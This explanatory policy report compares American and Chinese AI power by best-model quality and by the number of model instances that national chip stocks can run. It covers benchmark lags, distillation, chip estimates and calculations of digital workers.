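# Measuring National AI Power: Best-Model Quality or the Number of AI Instances a Country Can Run

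## What does it mean to measure a country's AI power?

National AI power is a country's ability to use artificial intelligence to get what it wants in research, business, espionage or war. Governments try to measure it to help decide which chips to export, how fast to let companies build new systems, and what to ask for in a treaty. The two most discussed measures are the quality of a country's best AI model and the number of copies of good models it can run at the same time. The United States leads China on both, but the leads look very different in size. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026, put the American lead at six to nine months in models and roughly sevenfold in computing capacity.

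### Making a model and running it

A language model, the kind of AI system at the centre of this competition, uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn one piece of text into another. Developers set the parameters through training. In its basic form, a program gives the model the start of a passage, such as "The capital of France is", compares the model's prediction with the real next word, and adjusts the parameters to make that word more likely. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. The parameters then stay fixed, and running the finished model to get answers or work from it is called inference.

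Models read and write text in tokens. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a 1,000-word memo is about 1,300 tokens. An instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own task. If a lawyer asks a model to summarise a contract while a programmer asks the same model to fix a bug, two instances are running. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second finishes the memo in under half a minute and, if it works continuously, writes more than three million words in a day.

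Training and inference both run on AI chips, processors that do many calculations in parallel. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents.

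Other analysts count in B300-equivalents, named after Nvidia's newer flagship chip. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that the B30A, which has half the B300's performance, is more than 12 times as fast as the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The institute's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* put the H200, which has the same processor as the H100, at almost six times an H20. By these figures, one B300 is worth about four H100s. That ratio depends on the type of operation counted, and Epoch AI calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy because a chip's real performance can differ from its specifications.

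According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), training programmes for the 2026 class of frontier models, the most capable in existence, cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and projections for late 2027 range from one to three billion. The finished model is a computer file that anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing. Some developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

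Each running instance of a model uses some chip memory and processing time. A group of chips can serve many instances at once by handling their requests in batches, but only up to a limit, beyond which more instances need more chips. A country that steals or downloads a rival's model may match its quality in an afternoon, but the number of instances it can run still depends on the chips it has access to.

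### Stating the two measures exactly

Model quality means how hard a task a model can do, and how reliably. A country's model quality is the quality of the best model its developers have produced by a given date. Analysts usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and often express the difference between two countries as a lag. If an American model first reached a certain score in January and a Chinese model first reached it in July, the lag is six months.

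Inference capacity means how much model work a country can run at once. Counted in instances of a named model, it is:

instances = (H100-equivalents × share of them used for inference) ÷ H100-equivalents needed per instance

A country with a million H100-equivalents that uses 40 per cent of them for inference can run 800,000 instances of a model that needs half an H100-equivalent per instance. If it moved another 40 per cent of them from training and research, it could run 1.6 million without buying more chips. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of competition between states, splits national computing in the same way. It estimates that training has recently used nearly 70 per cent of AI data-centre capacity and projects that inference will overtake training in the next five to ten years, though it describes its findings as notional and preliminary.

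A count of instances means little unless the model is specified, because larger models need more hardware per instance. Using the formula also requires deciding whose chips to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, mostly rent their computing from cloud companies. The chips located in a country (its hosted capacity) can therefore differ from the chips its firms can use anywhere (its accessible capacity).

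Suppose country A has the better model and country B runs ten times as many copies of a weaker one. Each instance attempts a task ten times a day.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Attempts per day | 1 million | 10 million |
| Routine task: success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Routine task: successes per day | 600,000 | 5 million |
| Hard task: success rate | 0.1% | 0.02% |
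| Hard task: successes per day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hardest task: success rate | 0.001% | 0 |
| Hardest task: successes per day | 10 | 0 |

Country A ranks first by model quality, and country B ranks first by number of instances. Because B runs ten times as many instances, it gets more done on any task where its model succeeds more than a tenth as often as A's, such as one where it succeeds a fifth as often. On the hardest task, B's extra instances don't help. This comparison assumes that someone can easily tell a success from a failure, which is true of cracking a password but much less true of writing a sound legal opinion.

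The United States leads China on both measures, so their ranking does not depend on which one is used. Other countries' rankings can easily change with the measure. A country that has large data centres but no model developers, and runs downloaded models, would rank high on the number of instances but would not rank at all on quality.

### How the question came up

The argument over which measure to trust took hold in early 2025 because of the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. By 27 January its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day. The benchmark gap suddenly looked small, and CSIS judged DeepSeek's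 models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024.

DeepSeek reported that training V3, the base model for R1, took 2,788,000 chip-hours, which at $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million. That figure covered only the final training run. Many commentators concluded from it that a country did not need huge numbers of advanced chips to compete, a conclusion CSIS called wrong. The consultancy SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

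Together, those two estimates mostly resolve the puzzle. Fifty thousand chips supply 2,788,000 chip-hours in about 56 hours. Nobody could spread a training run that evenly over a mixed stock of chips, but the calculation shows roughly how small a part of a laboratory's year one run can take up. A country with far fewer chips than its rival can still make one very good model, but it cannot make as many or run them as widely.

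In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025), Lennart Heim argued that a country's total computing power matters more than parity on benchmarks because it determines how many "virtual employees" the country can deploy. He estimated that America had roughly ten times as much computing power as China.

By October 2026, several heads of American AI companies had called for pacing, which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy existing models. That month, Parrack (2026) argued in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that it probably could, because its real advantage was a lead of about nine to one in computing. He gave less weight to its lead of a few months in research, which China might erase by stealing a model's parameters or by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which cheaply copies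 part of its ability). Someone who thinks model quality decides the contest will see pacing as giving away the US lead.

### An older problem: measuring national power

Scholars of international relations have tried to quantify the power of states for more than half a century, and they have faced the same choice between size and quality. The most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability. It grew out of a data set that J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey described in 1972, and the Correlates of War project still maintains it. The project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022 and six resources: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. The index for each year is the average of a state's shares of the world total for the six resources. A state with 20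 per cent of the world's people, 15 per cent of its city dwellers, 10 per cent of its energy use and 5 per cent of each of the other three scores 0.10, while a state that had everything would score 1. The highest score on record is that of the United States in 1945, according to the documentation for peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a tool for researchers who use the data.

The index adds up a state's resources without accounting for how well the state uses them. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argued that such totals overstate the power of poor and populous countries, because they count output and soldiers without subtracting what the state must spend to feed, police and protect its own people. He proposed multiplying GDP, as a measure of size, by GDP per head, as a rough measure of efficiency. A country with a GDP of 10 and a population of 10 would score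 10 × 1 = 10, while one with a GDP of 5 and a population of 1 would score 5 × 5 = 25. Beckley tested this measure on past wars and disputes and found that it predicted the winners better than GDP alone or the Composite Index. Nineteenth-century China fits his argument, since it had one of the largest economies in the world but lost repeatedly to smaller, richer states.

Beckley's formula has its own weakness, because it counts GDP twice. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, recalls that Nigeria's GDP rose by 89 per cent overnight in 2014, when statisticians revised how they calculated it. No serious scholar thought Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful, but with an unchanged population, its score under the formula would have been about 3.6 times as high.

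A similar measure for AI, which multiplied the number of instances by the quality of the model, would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Benchmark scores generally have no true zero, unlike dollars and people. For example, two models that score 150 and 140 on an index are about 7 per cent apart. Subtracting 100 from every score changes nothing about the models, but it puts them 25 per cent apart.

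Kitchen goes further and argues that a single total of national power makes little or no sense, because one kind of resource rarely converts into another and what counts as power depends on the purpose. He would measure one domain at a time and add resources together only when they are similar enough to substitute for each other. By that standard, counting instances is reasonable as long as they all run the same model, since few resources are as uniform as copies of one model. If the models differ, someone has to show how many weaker instances replace a stronger one, and the answer may well vary between tasks such as customer service and code-breaking.

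### Four tests for a good measure

A useful measure of AI power should predict outcomes, rely on what outsiders can observe, be hard to fake, and not become outdated quickly.

Beckley tested his formula by how well it predicted outcomes. That test is the hardest to apply to AI, because AI has not yet determined the outcome of a war or long rivalry. The evidence has to come from narrower contests, such as research projects and attacks on computer networks. A single result is weak evidence either way. As Kitchen points out, few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, although it failed to achieve its aims there.

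Best-model quality and the number of AI instances a country can run are both hard to measure. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* remarks that neither government, and none of the companies, has an incentive to disclose progress or constraints. Anyone can test a published model, but its developer may have a better one it has not released. Epoch AI bases its chip estimates largely on company accounts, and its 90 per cent confidence intervals mostly span a factor of about two. A ninefold lead would still be clear despite errors of that size, but a 20 per cent lead would be impossible to confirm. Epoch AI also tries to count chips delivered, some of which may not yet be running in a data centre.

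Faking can make a country look stronger or weaker than it is. A developer can inflate a benchmark score by training on the test questions, and a government that fears a rival's reaction may prefer to look weak. Countries can hide hardware too. RAND describes how the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produced about three million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of export rules. Together, the dies gave China computing power equal to roughly a million H100s. Honest mistakes can distort scores just as much. When Correlates of War corrected a single typing error in Russia's military personnel for 2000, Russia's score for that year fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

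A lead in model quality fades quickly. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that matching a 2023 model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train took less than ten million by 2026, and concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model. Chips last for several years, and a rival cannot copy them by downloading a file. But the world's stock of chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of it even if no chip ever wore out, so a national total that is two years old describes only a small part of what is running now.

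## How big is the gap between the best American and Chinese models?

In late 2026, estimates of how far the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones ranged from about three to nine months. Much of the spread comes from analysts comparing different models on different tests and measuring the gap from different dates.

### Turning test results into one number

A percentage on one benchmark is a poor guide to a country's standing, because strong models soon all score near the top of an easy test. Analysts therefore combine many tests, often using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for examinations. It gives every task a difficulty and every model an ability on the same scale, and assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. A program then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. Analysts can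 compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, uses this method. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten:

odds for the stronger model = odds for the weaker model × 10^(score difference ÷ 400)

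If one model solves a task half the time, a model 100 points stronger solves it 64 per cent of the time, and a model 400 points stronger solves it 91 per cent of the time (odds of ten to one).

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also puts many benchmarks on a single scale. In data from May 2026, OpenAI's original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126, GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150, and GPT-5.5 Pro of April 2026 scores 159. The margins of error are wide, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 151.6 with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. Perfect scores cause a further problem, because a model that never fails has infinite odds of success. Epoch AI has to replace them with a lower score, and 99.9 per cent implies about ten times the odds of 99 per cent. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects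 Epoch AI's results.

The research firm Artificial Analysis ranks new models with its Intelligence Index. The mix of tests in that index changes between versions, so the firm also publishes a Progress Index for comparisons over time.

Chatbot Arena compares models without an answer key. People type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. Votes can hide large differences between models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although OpenAI's mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. A 56 per cent preference rate is a gap of only 42 points on the usual rating scale.

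### From points to months

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.2 points a month. The interval around Kimi K2.6's score is about 11 points wide, which is nine months of progress at that pace. Errors that shift all scores together cancel out when two models are compared, so the gap between them can be more certain than either score. Even so, the index isn't precise enough to measure a lag to the nearest month.

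Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in Chatbot Arena ratings. That percentage means little because the ratings have no true zero. The gap was roughly 39 points, so voters would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time, much as they preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini. A gap in points can be interpreted only on its own scale, and scales change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the OpenAI model an Epoch score of 166, while *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 169. Three points correspond to two and a half months, so an analyst who mixed the two editions could almost double a three-month lag or almost erase it.

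The other way to measure the lag is to find the first American model that equalled or beat the Chinese model's score and count the days between the two releases. The two methods can give very different results. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and 8 points, but at the usual pace 8 points would take seven months. This is probably partly because American scores rise in jumps. If the first American model to pass a Chinese score beats it by several points, the second method ignores those extra points and gives too short a lag.

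Two Chinese releases in April 2026 show how much a small difference in score can change the look-back. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, just below GPT-5, which was eight months older. Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days later and scored 1.7 points more. That put it above GPT-5, so its look-back goes to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. A gain equal to six weeks of progress cut the measured lag by three months.

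Measuring the lag in months also obscures changes in the speed of progress. If progress doubled to 28 points a year, the ability gap for a rival that stayed four months behind would grow from under 5 points to more than 9. Progress may already be speeding up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, above the earlier trend.

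### Why the estimates for late 2026 differ

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the shortest estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using the look-back method on the Progress Index. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag was only 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights. It grew over the following month even though Kimi did not get worse, because a lag counted up to today is shortest at a launch and grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release. The lag also depends on which date counts as the launch. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot was already selling access on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1. The earlier date is better for measuring national power, because a country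 can use a model before the developer publishes its weights.

The gap changed more on the Intelligence Index. Willison reported that Kimi scored 55 in October, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points. New American releases probably account for most of the increase, though a change in the index's mix of tests could also have contributed.

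Other analysts find longer lags than Raschka does. Epoch AI has a separate cybersecurity index, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The table compares their results with Dan Wang's estimate of the American lead.

| Estimate (2026) | Chinese model | What it measures | Lag |
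|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
| Wang, November | Best Chinese models | General ability | 6–9 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | 7 months |
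| CAISI, spring | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons give nearly the same result because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's count, about three months further back than Kimi. But *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer Anthropic, observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be starting to keep their best models private. Where that is true, comparing open and closed models makes China look further behind than it is.

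**Choice of benchmark.** The gap is wide on some tests and almost invisible on others. These are some of CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and two American models, in per cent:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
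| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Building browser attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The best models already score near the top of the mathematics and science tests, so those tests can't show much of a difference. PortBench is harder, and CAISI has never published it, so no developer can have trained on its tasks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If the same ratio applied to Raschka's three months, the gap would be close to six months, the bottom of Wang's range. The analysis also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret sometimes run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may run the models badly.

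Developers also choose which tests to report. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A week later, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on hacking tasks, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

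A model's lag in cyber capability can be partly deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before publishing the weights. A low cyber score for such a model is weak evidence about what Moonshot could build for the Chinese state.

**Unreleased models.** Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and it beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57 per cent to 41. An index that left it out would have understated the American lead. Chinese companies can also hold models back, but outsiders cannot compare the two countries' unreleased models.

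A model usually scores higher if it can spend more tokens on each task, so a fair comparison needs a common budget. AISI set that budget in tokens, allowing every model up to 100 million for each attempt at a long simulated attack. At list prices, such a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A government could therefore buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, though DeepSeek's model got less far in the attack than Opus 4.5.

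The longer estimates are probably more accurate for hard, unfamiliar work, and the shorter ones for ordinary tasks. A test by Epoch AI is consistent with this. Mantell and Stewart report that researchers gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones, such as coding and data analysis.

### How a lead can vanish

A developer that publishes a model's weights immediately gives up its lead, and AISI stresses that the developer can never take the copies back. At present, this mostly benefits countries other than China. American companies can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run it on their own chips, while the best American open-weight model is weaker than Kimi. Moonshot has a practical reason to publish, because other firms with spare chips could run the model for customers it can't serve. *China's open AI strategy is changing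 the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had exhausted its computing capacity.

Distillation works on closed models too, because a rival needs only the model's answers, and relatively few of them. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $80,000 and 100 billion $2 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

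In its May paper, Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models on a large scale, using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its access restrictions. It said those laboratories stay close to the American ones through two workarounds, distillation and the use of smuggled or offshore American chips. Anthropic sells its models and wants tighter export controls, so it has reasons to stress both. OpenAI and Google have also condemned distillation, but these statements don't establish how much of the Chinese models' quality comes from it.

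Epoch AI, working from the outside on what it called patchy evidence, guessed that distillation cuts the computing needed by a factor of several, but probably not ten. Small copies lose much of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, solved 79.8 per cent of problems on a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 per cent. Copies also tend to do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, which would help explain why public tests show a smaller gap than private ones. And a model learns long, multi-step work largely by trial and error in practice environments, which the rival still has to build and pay for.

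American companies tightened their defences against distillation in the summer of 2026, creating a rough natural experiment. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese site ifeng, 佘 (2026) reports that Chinese developers released only small, fast models for the next two months while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one flagship after another, and that many observers concluded Chinese AI had depended on distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro then cut the gap on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. 佘 treats this as a refutation of that conclusion and cites Moonshot's statement that the advances in K3 came from its own designs.

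The evidence is weaker than that, because K3.1 Pro builds on K3, which Moonshot trained before the quiet months, and a company that had collected Claude's answers earlier could have kept using them. The gap has also reopened since. On the other hand, two slow months are well within the normal pace of releases. The evidence is consistent with the crackdown having widened the gap a little or having had no effect.

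Stealing a model's weights would have a more sudden effect, cutting the lag to zero the day it happened. The thief would get the whole model, including abilities its owner has not offered to customers. The lag would start growing again with the victim's next release, unless the thief also had the data, methods and chips to build a successor. Anthropic does not list weight theft among its explanations for how Chinese laboratories keep up.

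### Do the richest laboratories pull ahead?

Epoch AI argues that copying can't fully make up for a tenfold shortage of computing. Poorer laboratories invent clever methods, but richer ones can test more ideas, pay more for researchers, and read whatever their rivals publish. Even a laboratory that understood a new American model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own version, and American laboratories would keep improving their models during that time. On this view, the gap has stayed steady because the ratio of American to Chinese computing has been roughly constant, and it will grow if American data centres expand faster than Chinese ones. Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

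The government testers disagree about the recent trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI's tests showed the gap widening up to DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI found the lag shrinking in hacking, where open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. But it warned that the newest American models had made unusually large jumps that Chinese developers might not match.

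Over a longer period, the lag has risen and fallen without a clear trend. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its launch in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Tunguz (2026) describes a similar pattern in Chatbot Arena votes since 2023, with open models catching up and closed models then pulling ahead again.

Anthropic believes the United States could extend its lead to between 12 and 24 months by stopping both smuggling and distillation. No 2026 estimate of the lead comes close to that. If the present pattern holds, American models will have each new ability for two to nine months before Chinese models do, and the lead's value depends on how much the United States can do with the ability in that time.

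## How can one estimate how many AI instances a stock of chips can run?

Companies don't publish how many copies of a model they are running, so analysts work the number out from the chips. The general formula is:

instances = chips × share used for inference × speed per chip × utilisation ÷ computing needed per instance

The earlier version of this formula combined the last three factors. Separating them makes it easier to see which are facts and which are guesses.

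The number of chips is the least uncertain input to the estimate. In autumn 2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI's total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 800,000 to 1.4 million.

Estimates of the share used for inference differ by a factor of about two. Epoch AI used 44 per cent for OpenAI. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, guessed that a leading developer used 30 per cent of its computing that year to serve customers and another 20 per cent to run models that generate training data for other models. Generating this data also occupies chips, so whether to count it depends on the purpose of the estimate.

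Manufacturers publish the speed of their chips. An H100, for example, can do about 2 × 10^15 (two million billion) 8-bit operations a second. But running a model also depends on how fast a chip can fetch data, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips on memory and on communication between chips as well. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that capacity for running agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

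Utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. It is low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and because companies keep spare machines for busy hours. Epoch AI assumed 5 to 30 per cent and Dean 10 per cent. Analysts can easily count the memory delays twice by applying such figures to a speed that already reflects them. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an estimate for early 2026, uses 50 per cent, but starts from 3,000 tokens a second for a server of eight chips. That speed is already far below what the chips' specifications would allow, so the 50 per cent has to cover only spare capacity.

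The computing power an instance needs is the number of operations per token multiplied by the number of tokens it writes each second. A model does about two operations per token for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Many large models activate only a small part of their parameters for any one token. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but activates 32 billion at a time, so it needs at least 64 billion operations per token. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, but Epoch AI guessed that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which would mean 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

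### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) applied this reasoning to OpenAI. They counted digital workers, defining one as the amount of AI output equal to what a human does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do.

The estimate starts from the 480,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using for inference. At full speed, those chips would do about 8 × 10^25 operations a day. Allowing for low utilisation reduces this to roughly 10^25, which implies that the chips were running at about 12 per cent of their top speed. Dividing by 100 to 600 billion operations per token gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day, which the estimate rounds to between 10 and 100 trillion.

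They then estimated the same quantity from usage. ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, which would grow to about 4 billion by September at the growth rate of the time. At 4,000 tokens per message, ChatGPT would account for 16 trillion tokens a day. Software that calls OpenAI's models directly might add a quarter as many, for a total of 20 trillion. Mixing the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

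As a check, they noted that Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day. Google's total very likely includes input tokens as well as output tokens, as Epoch AI later remarked, which weakens the comparison.

The last step converts tokens into working days, which the researchers did in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives about 80 million digital workers. But a model may need more or fewer tokens than a person to do the same work, so the second way uses tests by the research group METR, which gave AI models programming tasks that take people a known time. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day would therefore take 800,000 to 8 million tokens,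 which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

The researchers combined these into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range. They stressed that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because its models could do only some of the tasks in those jobs.

The same 19 trillion tokens a day equal 220 million tokens a second, enough for 4.4 million instances writing 50 tokens a second around the clock. Each would write 4.3 million tokens a day. One instance does the work of 18 people by the thinking-speed measure, but only about half the work of one person by the most pessimistic reading of METR's data.

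The inputs are more than a year old. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year. Tripling the computing and leaving everything else unchanged would raise the median to about 21 million.

### Tokens read and tokens written

Other analysts have reused the method with different figures for the number of tokens in a day's work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides OpenAI's roughly 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, a figure taken from a benchmark of AI research tasks. This gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million.

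The 500,000 figure counts only the tokens the models wrote. According to Casey Milkweed's *Compute as People*, the models in the benchmark read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 in an average eight-hour run. An agent sends the history of its task back to the model at every step, so the model reads the same text many times. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reported that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on the model marketplace OpenRouter, against 1.4 trillion for people, and that the agents were mostly rereading. Rereading takes much less computation than reading new text, because the chips keep the earlier results in memory, but it still takes some.

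Usage totals can therefore mislead. China's models handled more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). At 240,000 tokens per working day, that would be 2 billion digital workers, more than China's population. But if the models read 8 tokens for each one they write, as is typical of chat, or 25, as is typical of coding, they wrote only 19 to 56 trillion of those tokens. Huxiu's *中国日均Token调用量突破500万亿，统计口径与商业价值引发讨论* (2026) also reports that narrow and broad definitions of usage can give totals for the same company that differ almost fourfold.

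### Dividing by the brain

An older method divides the available computing power by that of a human brain, without counting tokens. Forecasters often put the brain's computing power at 10^15 operations a second. OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day are about 1.2 × 10^20 a second, equivalent to about 116,000 brains.

Denain and colleagues wrote that 116,000 is around 500 times smaller than their own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is only about 60. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of more than 50 million workers. The article's summary line does include the phrase "tens of millions", so the ratio may be left over from an earlier draft. The comparison is also between brains that run all day and workers who work eight hours. Counted in eight-hour shifts, the same chips would supply 350,000 workers, and the gap would shrink to a factor of 20.

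The brain's computing power is uncertain, and some researchers prefer an estimate of 10^14 operations a second, which would give ten times as many workers. A more basic problem is that today's models aren't built like brains, so the figure is a poor guide to how much computing any of them needs. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which projects how many AI minds the world's chips could support, used both a small present-day language model and a whole human brain as the unit. Its middle projections for 2030 run from 60,000 to 400 million. Part of that range comes from a tenfold difference in the share of computing set aside for such minds, and the rest, a factor of more than 600, comes from the choice of unit.

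### Reusing the chips that trained the model

A developer that has just finished training a model can use the same chips to run copies of it, so the training run gives a quick estimate that requires almost no inside knowledge. Suppose the run processes 10 trillion tokens in 100 days, or about 1.2 million a second. Training takes roughly three times as many operations per token as running the model, because it also involves working out how to adjust every parameter. Working equally efficiently, the chips could then process about 3.5 million tokens a second, enough for about 70,000 instances writing 50 tokens a second each. The model's size doesn't affect the estimate, because a larger model slows training and running in the same proportion.

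Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time than when they train a model, which makes the estimate too high. But the estimate is also too low because it counts only the chips that trained the model, and a finished model can run on others. If the training run used a tenth of a company's chips, the company could run ten times as many copies by stopping its other work. If the model could do valuable jobs, the company could also outbid other customers for rented chips. If the model leaked or its developer published it, it would soon be running on chips all over the world.

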